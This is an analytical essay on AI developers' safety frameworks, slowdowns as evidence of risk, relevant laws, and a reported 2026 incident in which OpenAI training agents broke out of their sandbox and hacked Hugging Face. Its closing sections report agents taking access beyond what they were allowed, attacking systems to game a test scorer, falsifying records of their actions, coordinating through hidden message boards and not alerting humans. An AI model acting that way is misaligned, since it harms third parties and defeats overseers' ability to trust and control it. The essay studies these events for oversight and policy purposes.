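The table keeps the 60% fixed to make the comparison simple, but in practice it would change too. Publicity or legal pressure would also push companies that do see a danger to slow. If 80% of them slowed under that pressure, the answer would be 41% instead of 34%. A high cost would deter some companies that do see a danger. If only 30% of them slowed when nobody demanded it, the 72% would fall to 56%. The strength of a slowdown as evidence depends on the ratio between the chance that a company slows if it sees a danger and the chance that it slows if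 it doesn't. Other reasons to slow weaken that evidence only if they make the ratio smaller.

The August slowdown looks most like the case with outside pressure. OpenAI had promised to slow down under certain conditions, it had just had a very public accident, and politicians were asking questions. If it was that case, the slowdown should change our estimate of the risks only a little.

Anthropic's decision in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public is probably closer to a slowdown that nobody demanded. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes it as an unusual step that Anthropic took because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release. But selected partners still got access, which reduced what Anthropic gave up, and according to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic has built a safety narrative that strengthens its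 market position. Both points make the decision less informative.

Nobody can yet replace these made-up figures with measured ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. With so few cases, there is no record of how often companies slow down when there is a hidden danger and when there isn't.

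Even if we knew there was a 72% chance of a hidden risk at one company, we wouldn't know what the risk was or whether any other company shared it.

### Counting the break-in only once

All the probabilities in the example are conditional on the break-in. The 30% is our estimate after hearing about it, and the 60% and 30% are the chances that a company slows down after such an incident.

Suppose that in an ordinary month, a company with the hidden risk has a 15% chance of a serious incident, and a company without it has a 3% chance. Suppose also that companies slow down only after incidents, and that they do so 60% of the time if they have the risk and 30% of the time if they don't. Then 9% of companies with the risk slow down each month, compared with 0.9% of companies without it. Slowdowns are ten times as common among companies with the risk, so a slowdown looks like very strong evidence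 of it.

But most of that factor of ten comes from the incident. An incident is five times as likely if the risk exists, and a slowdown after an incident is only twice as likely. Someone who started at 8% should move to about 30% on hearing of the break-in and then to 46% on hearing of the slowdown. If they moved to 30% because of the break-in and then applied the full factor of ten to the slowdown, they would end up at 81%. (NRC analysts have to watch for a similar mistake. Their models already allow for equipment being out of service for planned maintenance, so they have to avoid adding the same outage again when they analyse an event.)

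The same goes for anything else the public knew before the slowdown. By 18 August, OpenAI had already announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Suppose this announcement and OpenAI's earlier promise made a slowdown 95% likely whether or not there was some further danger. Then the slowdown is no evidence either way about that danger, and our estimate of its probability should stay at 30%.

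A full public investigation would also leave less for a slowdown to reveal. A company can only act on what it knows, so if investigators publish everything it knew, we can judge the danger directly. The company's reaction then adds nothing about the danger, though it may still tell us something about the company's character. OpenAI's announcement came before its technical report, and Forlini noted at the time that the public was still waiting for key details of the break-in. The slowdown was therefore more informative on the day than after the reports came out. Anyone who changed their mind on 18 August should have been ready to reverse part of that change once they could read the evidence.

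Some information did stay private. The reports were about the break-in, but OpenAI said that part of its concern came from models it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". This is more useful than the pause in one way, because Altman named the kind of problem he had in mind. It is only a statement, but it was an awkward one to make while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

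### Other reasons to slow down

A company might slow down after an incident for at least six reasons other than private alarm. Each makes a slowdown more likely even if there is no hidden danger, and each predicts something that we could in principle check.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would point to private alarm instead |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering repair | Work restarts as soon as each system passes its new security checks | Work stays on hold after the repairs, until the company has tested the model's behaviour |
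| Compliance with a safety framework | The slowdown starts when a model reaches a threshold and covers only what the policy requires | It starts earlier, or covers models below the threshold |
| Legal or political pressure | It follows a demand, and other companies facing the same demand also slow | It starts before outsiders know of any problem |
| Reputation | The company stops work that the public will hear about and carries on with the rest | An audit finds that the company also stopped costly work it had never mentioned |
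| Weak model performance | The company retrains the model to improve it, and independent tests are disappointing | The model performs well, and the company mainly changes its safeguards |
| Shortage of compute | The freed chips go straight to customers or to another large training run | The chips sit idle or go to safety tests |

There is fairly good evidence for engineering repair in August. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, told reporters that everything it was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. This is in tension with the company's statement to reporters that the safeguards weren't a direct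 reaction to Hugging Face. But OpenAI had also said it was holding the run partly to gather more evidence of alignment, which is a concern about the model rather than the infrastructure it runs on. Outsiders would need to see that evidence to know how much it mattered to the decision.

Compliance explains much of the slowdown, but not all of it. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. But OpenAI staff had said earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also extended its new monitoring to training and tool-using tests of models at the level of Sol, an earlier and less capable model than Astra. Both facts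 suggest that OpenAI had a reason to slow down besides the Critical threshold, though that reason may just have been the security repairs.

Comparing companies helps a little in judging whether political pressure caused a slowdown. Anthropic faced much of the same national debate and the same voluntary federal review, but four days before OpenAI's announcement it said that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. So general pressure on the industry can't fully explain OpenAI's decision. However, OpenAI had just broken into Hugging Face and was under more pressure than Anthropic, so the comparison can't rule out pressure as the cause.

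Reputation includes a company's reputation with its own staff. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause may be better evidence of what the researchers feared than of what the leadership feared. The researchers' fears are still some evidence of risk, since they had seen the models.

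Weak performance is an unlikely explanation for the slowdown because the model reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework, although customers also pay for other skills. A compute shortage is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't said what it did with the freed chips. Its customer products and smaller experiments kept running, as we would expect under either explanation.

Several of these reasons can apply at once, which makes a slowdown more likely. If there were two independent reasons to slow down, each with a 30% chance of being enough, a company with no hidden risk would slow 51% of the time, about as often as in the example with publicity and legal pressure. A critic of the alarm reading can therefore rely on a few moderately plausible rival explanations without proving any one of them, provided that they don't raise the chance of slowing just as much when the hidden risk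 is real.

### When a company does not slow down

If a slowdown is some evidence of danger, then carrying on must be some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a company that saw a danger would stop. In the original example, 40% of companies with the hidden risk carry on, as do 70% of those without it. Seeing a company carry on would therefore lower our estimate of the probability that it has the risk from 30% to about 20%.

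In a race, a company's decision not to slow down would hardly lower an outsider's estimate of the danger. Nick Moës, who runs the policy organisation The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down while its rivals don't, eWeek reports. A race raises D, the cost of slowing down in the earlier formula. If slowing down costs $5 billion instead of $1 billion and brings no other benefits, a company that would lose $20 billion in an accident carries on unless it thinks the accident is more than 25% likely. A company that privately put the chance at 20% would therefore carry on, just as one that saw no danger would.

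Suppose that in a race only 10% of companies with the hidden risk slow down, and 5% of those without it. Seeing a company carry on then lowers our estimate that it has the risk only from 30% to 29%. A slowdown would raise the estimate to 46%, the same as in the original example, because a slowdown is still twice as likely if the risk exists. So it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic's models were safer than OpenAI's just because Anthropic carried on in August. Anthropic says that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might call for a pause. That may be true, but the evidence for it is in the 186-page report Anthropic published about those safeguards, which outsiders can examine.

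This balance could change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If 90% of companies with a hidden risk slowed down, and 60% of those without one did too, a slowdown would raise our estimate only to 39%, while carrying on would lower it to about 10%. But outsiders could update their estimates this way only if they could tell whether a company had really slowed down.

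## Capability thresholds as commitments: what the companies wrote

OpenAI had promised in writing to halt development at the Critical level, and keeping that promise could explain much of its August slowdown. But this explanation depends on how firm the promise was. It is easiest to promise to stop when a company would lose nothing by stopping, and frontier developers wrote their first safety frameworks when no model was near the thresholds. By 2026 some models were near them, and the companies had to decide whether to keep their promises or rewrite them.

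### Why it is hard to promise to stop

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But people can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build. Even if the government is sincere, its announcement fails because everyone can predict that it will later want to change its mind, and nothing prevents it from doing so.

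Another economist, Thomas Schelling, had already described the remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). You can make a promise or a threat believable by giving up the power to go back on it. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and its enemy knows this. You can also sign a contract with a penalty for breaking it, or leave the decision to someone who has no authority to give way.

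We can add a promise to the earlier inequality, in which a self-interested company slows down if p × L + B > D. There, p is the chance it privately gives to an accident, L is its own loss from one, B is any other benefit of slowing, and D is the cost of the delay. Let K be what the company loses by breaking a promise to stop, through fines, lost trust or staff who resign. It now stops if

p × L + B + K > D

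Suppose that stopping costs $1 billion and brings no other benefits, and that the company sees a 3% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion if it continues. The expected loss is $600 million, so the company stops only if breaking its promise would cost more than $400 million. But the company wrote the promise and can also rewrite it. If rewriting costs only $100 million in bad publicity, the company will do that and continue, even if openly breaking the promise would have cost $2 billion. The rules for changing a framework therefore matter as much as the rule about stopping.

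Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow to change, and suggested, for example, that Congress could pass economic policy rules that would take effect only after two years. Lawmakers could then still correct a bad rule, but not in time to escape a decision they already faced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not put such a delay in their frameworks.

### If-then commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that month. Holden Karnofsky gave the general idea a name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can do some dangerous thing, its developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily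 get that help.

Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can sign the same promise. Those who think such models are close get protection, while someone who thinks they are decades away expects to give up nothing by signing. This also weakens the promise, since some signatories will have agreed only because they never expected to have to give anything up.

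At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that twelve companies then wrote. All twelve explained how they would update their policies, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. The eight include Anthropic, so the count probably predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

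### The three current texts

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the third major version of the policy the company introduced in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a revision from April 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, opportunities for serious sabotage, and ability to automate research | Ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research, plus ability to get round basic oversight |
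| At which stage | Before major deployments, and during development if forecasts point to severe harm | In a risk report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones | Before a new model's first external release, with further checks on later versions |
| What follows at a threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Planned safeguards and a published argument about the risk. A delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards and a review before release. For AI research and evading oversight, also before high-risk internal use |
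| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group. The board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board must also approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can change the text | The same leadership, advised by the same group | The board, after consulting a separate trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

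Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical for hacking if, with no human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use. It also qualifies if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" after being told only a broad goal. (A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

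OpenAI didn't say whether its promise to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold covers all work on the model or only training that makes it more capable. Read literally, the promise lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security controls a Critical model needs. The safeguards must then reduce the risk enough during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

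In 2025, OpenAI gave examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level. On 1 September 2026, in the announcement in which it designated Astra, it described what Critical requires. At that level, a developer must prevent malicious people from using the model for serious attacks, and must be able to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, including during development. A company that writes such a standard before designating a model can satisfy the rule without halting.

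The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

The amendment process is also weak in Schelling's sense. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the internal advisory group for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group can't "filibuster". Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who would be hurt by a halt can also rewrite the rule that requires it. The board is the only body in the framework that can overrule them.

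*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but the company does not seem to have published the new version by the end of November 2026. OpenAI designated Astra using the 2025 definitions. Its November account of its safety practices may show where the broader approach is heading, but the account describes current practice and does not commit the company to any course of action when a model becomes too dangerous.

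Google DeepMind's framework has fewer provisions that could stop a project. A model that crosses the framework's hacking threshold needs adequate protection against theft or tampering, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. Development can otherwise continue. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April revision, welcomes the new lower warning levels but calls the governance section thin and notes that much still depends on Google's internal judgment.

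All three companies say they expect to revise their frameworks, and two do so often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions in less than two years. Anthropic had published eight versions by May 2026, four of them within about three months.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't.

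GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the example of RAND Security Level 4, a security standard meant to withstand most operations by leading state hacking groups. Anthropic now presents it as a recommendation for the industry. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided binding the company in advance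 to a fixed course.

The image comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It worked because his sailors controlled the ropes and had orders to ignore him. Anthropic had set its own commitments, so it could also undo them.

The collective action argument is sound if rivals would carry on and if having a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer. Neither is obvious, because a company that stopped might persuade others to follow, and a company that stays in the race adds to the competitive pressure it complains about. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

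On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Time inconsistency predicts that a company will loosen a promise at about that point. But companies also learn what is wrong with a threshold as they approach it, so the timing fits Anthropic's explanation too.

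The replacement is better evidence of how much the policy still binds Anthropic. The company dropped a promise about what it would do and added several about what it would disclose, which make a reckless decision easier to notice but don't prevent it. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. In some cases it must let an outside reviewer read a nearly complete version of a report and publish a critique. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewer.

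In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argues that if the pledge had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have written that. The critic calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any developer's safety promises as worthless.

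"Broke" is probably too strong, because Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and there is no public case in which it reached a threshold without the required safeguards and refused to pause. But the critics have a good point that outsiders shouldn't have relied on the pledge if the company could withdraw it just before it became hard to keep.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company is free to do that, so the statement isn't a commitment. Anthropic's February policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company was apparently using this freedom when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking abilities.

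### When a rival does less

Each of the three companies allows for rivals that take fewer precautions, but on different terms.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly demanding, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

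Google DeepMind treats a rival's weaker safeguards as one factor in its ordinary assessment. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. It may also accept a level of security that matches other companies'. The framework does not require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on this reasoning.

Both clauses are reasonable for a single release, because safeguards on one model do little good if a similar model lacks them. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer with a comparable model effectively sets the standard for all of them. The total risk can also rise even when each model adds little, because each new one gives an attacker another chance to find a weakness.

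Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, which it defines by an ability to double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make that argument about their own models, Anthropic would delay until its protections were at least as good as theirs.

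The promise to delay does not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Such a promise would arguably matter most in that situation, which Anthropic used to justify the rewrite. The board and the trust would then have to explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it relied heavily on the risks that other companies were already creating.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's view that developers need to act together. On 30 November it called for shared safety thresholds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next threshold, starting with evidence that it can monitor its models well enough. OpenAI wants to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially.

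A shared rule reduces D in the inequality, because a company loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too. The proposal would also require companies to agree on a scale. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score, perhaps combined with other tests. It acknowledges that such scores don't show whether people can control a model.

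### What the thresholds cover badly

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, "Long-range Autonomy" comes closest to describing the July break-in. OpenAI defined it as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions amounting to a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the previous version, OpenAI tracked this ability under a broader category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI moved it to the list of research topics, which have no thresholds of their own, because it thought its understanding of how the harm would happen wasn't developed enough.

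In the same document, OpenAI warned that a model able to act autonomously for long periods and get past containment or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It listed tests in which a model tries to break out of weaker copies of its containment, but only as examples of possible precautions. The framework didn't require OpenAI to run them before testing a model's hacking skill.

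Propensity gets more attention in the other two frameworks. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers models with wide access inside an organisation and enough capacity for subterfuge to make a later catastrophe much more likely. The company promises to report on such models' propensities as well as their abilities. Google DeepMind has a warning level for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. When a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, taking the model's propensities into account.

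In both cases, though, the company looks at propensity only after it has found enough ability or access. This makes sense if a weak model can't do much damage whatever its propensities. It works less well if the company underestimates the model's ability, because then nobody has to examine its propensities. Similarly, if an OpenAI model reaches High or Critical in any tracked area and OpenAI discovers a propensity to undermine safeguards, the company's case for the safeguards has to hold up despite that propensity.

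None of the three companies sets a threshold for what many agents can do together. OpenAI lists collusion between a model and the models that oversee it as a research topic. Google DeepMind expects systems of models, rather than a single model, to speed up AI research. Neither company follows this with a rule about the size of a group or whether its members can communicate. OpenAI could test for group capabilities without changing its framework, since it already promises to test models with the best available supporting software, which could include software that runs many copies at once.

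The companies' commitments only partly cover models used just for research or testing. OpenAI covers significant internal agents and may test a model during development. Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports if the model adds significant risk or if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic has up to 30 days after deciding that a model qualifies to publish its analysis, which may come too late to make a test already in progress safer.

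Google DeepMind's framework requires misalignment safeguards for high-risk internal deployment but not for further development. A hacking test run on an unreleased model could count as either. If it counts as development, the framework requires the company to secure the model against theft but not to guard against the model harming other people.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but if it makes any material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

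The Act caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would make almost no difference to a company facing the $1 billion delay in the example above. The Act probably does more by making dishonesty risky, since it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company has followed its framework.

A commitment's legal force may also depend on which document contains it. OpenAI (2026) says its separate Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. The company uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where it goes beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, so California may have no power to enforce it unless the compliance document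 adopts it.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering only certain incidents that injure or kill people and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single event causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

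The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in is a borderline case at best, because nobody was hurt and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The Act may therefore not have required OpenAI to report it, although it was one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of the year.

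New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois' SB 315 also combines published frameworks with incident reports.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that would be $900 million, enough to change the decision in the earlier example.

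The code also fills some of the gaps in the companies' thresholds. It lists propensities, such as a tendency to collude with other AI systems, alongside capabilities as sources of what European law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm, and have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the code may not have applied to the main model in the July break-in, because the Act excludes research models.

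### Whether companies have kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

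A company with a low score could still have kept its promise, since it might have good security and prefer not to describe it. But outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that did nothing, so the promise gives them little reassurance.

Anthropic reviewed its own record after a year under its first policy and found several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. Its new policy then extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The company deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and the longer interval may have been sensible, but it also made the testing commitment easier to keep after the company had missed a deadline.

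A more serious example came in May 2025, when Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy did not strictly require this yet, but Anthropic did it as a precaution, before it had established that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

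Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The company has limited the review to procedure, so it should catch a late test or a missing report but won't show whether Anthropic was right to go ahead with a model.

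## The Hugging Face incident: what the investigations found

A safety framework can only help if the company notices that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice before the agents reached Hugging Face. Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first warning signs to the repairs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, examines the agents' conduct.

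### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent was trying to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal store of software packages, one of the few tools it could reach, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a different missing file. By 13 May, other agents were finding these notes and adding their own.

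By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw some forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say how the team responded.

A month later, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, agents taking the test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

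The agents carried on until their traffic knocked the store offline late on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that the agents had administrator control, and responded by taking the store down, revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the flaw and switching to a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, about two days after the fresh copy came online, and they had a new message board by that evening.

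On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the public internet. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons the outside investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

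Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. The two companies compared stolen credentials on 20 July and they matched. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

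The alert on 19 July came from a separate, later attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents took administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra, and used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Astra itself took no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending one another over 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents never took part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. This suggests that whether an agent joined depended mostly on whether it had found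 the board.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it launched, so these shares don't show whether the research model was more inclined to attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, although many early news accounts said they broke in to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they got each answer, so most of their later work went into fooling that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

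The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

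OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have them from trying to conceal how they got them.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent did refuse to take part, and one dropped a plan to email a researcher for access after a different agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Across about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

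At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agent's actions. These were small tests, and the aim was to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

### How far to trust the outside report

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available on the first two visits captured only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered the falsified records, one of their most important findings, on the third visit, so a two-day investigation would have missed them.

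The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. They also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it, the two questions that matter most for deciding whether the risk is systemic. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of all these subjects.

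OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

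The sharpest criticism concerns the missing week. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI or copied their model's weights out of the company. He doubts that either happened. OpenAI wrote only a few paragraphs about this attack and didn't discuss either possibility.

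Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI for not publishing the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside report describes some of the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified software flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other route.

The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and they have a reasonable case, since OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts when no law required it to. But they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls while drafting. They stand by their conclusions, many of which are embarrassing for OpenAI. The narrow scope is a more serious weakness. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the questions. Most of the questions resembled those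 in an earlier METR proposal for such investigations, but the two sides left out the proposal's questions about training and wider patterns.

### Six causes, and what a threshold could have done

A capability threshold is designed to catch only one of the causes, the agents' hacking ability. But OpenAI was still measuring that ability when the agents got out, and a score for one agent wouldn't have measured what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones.

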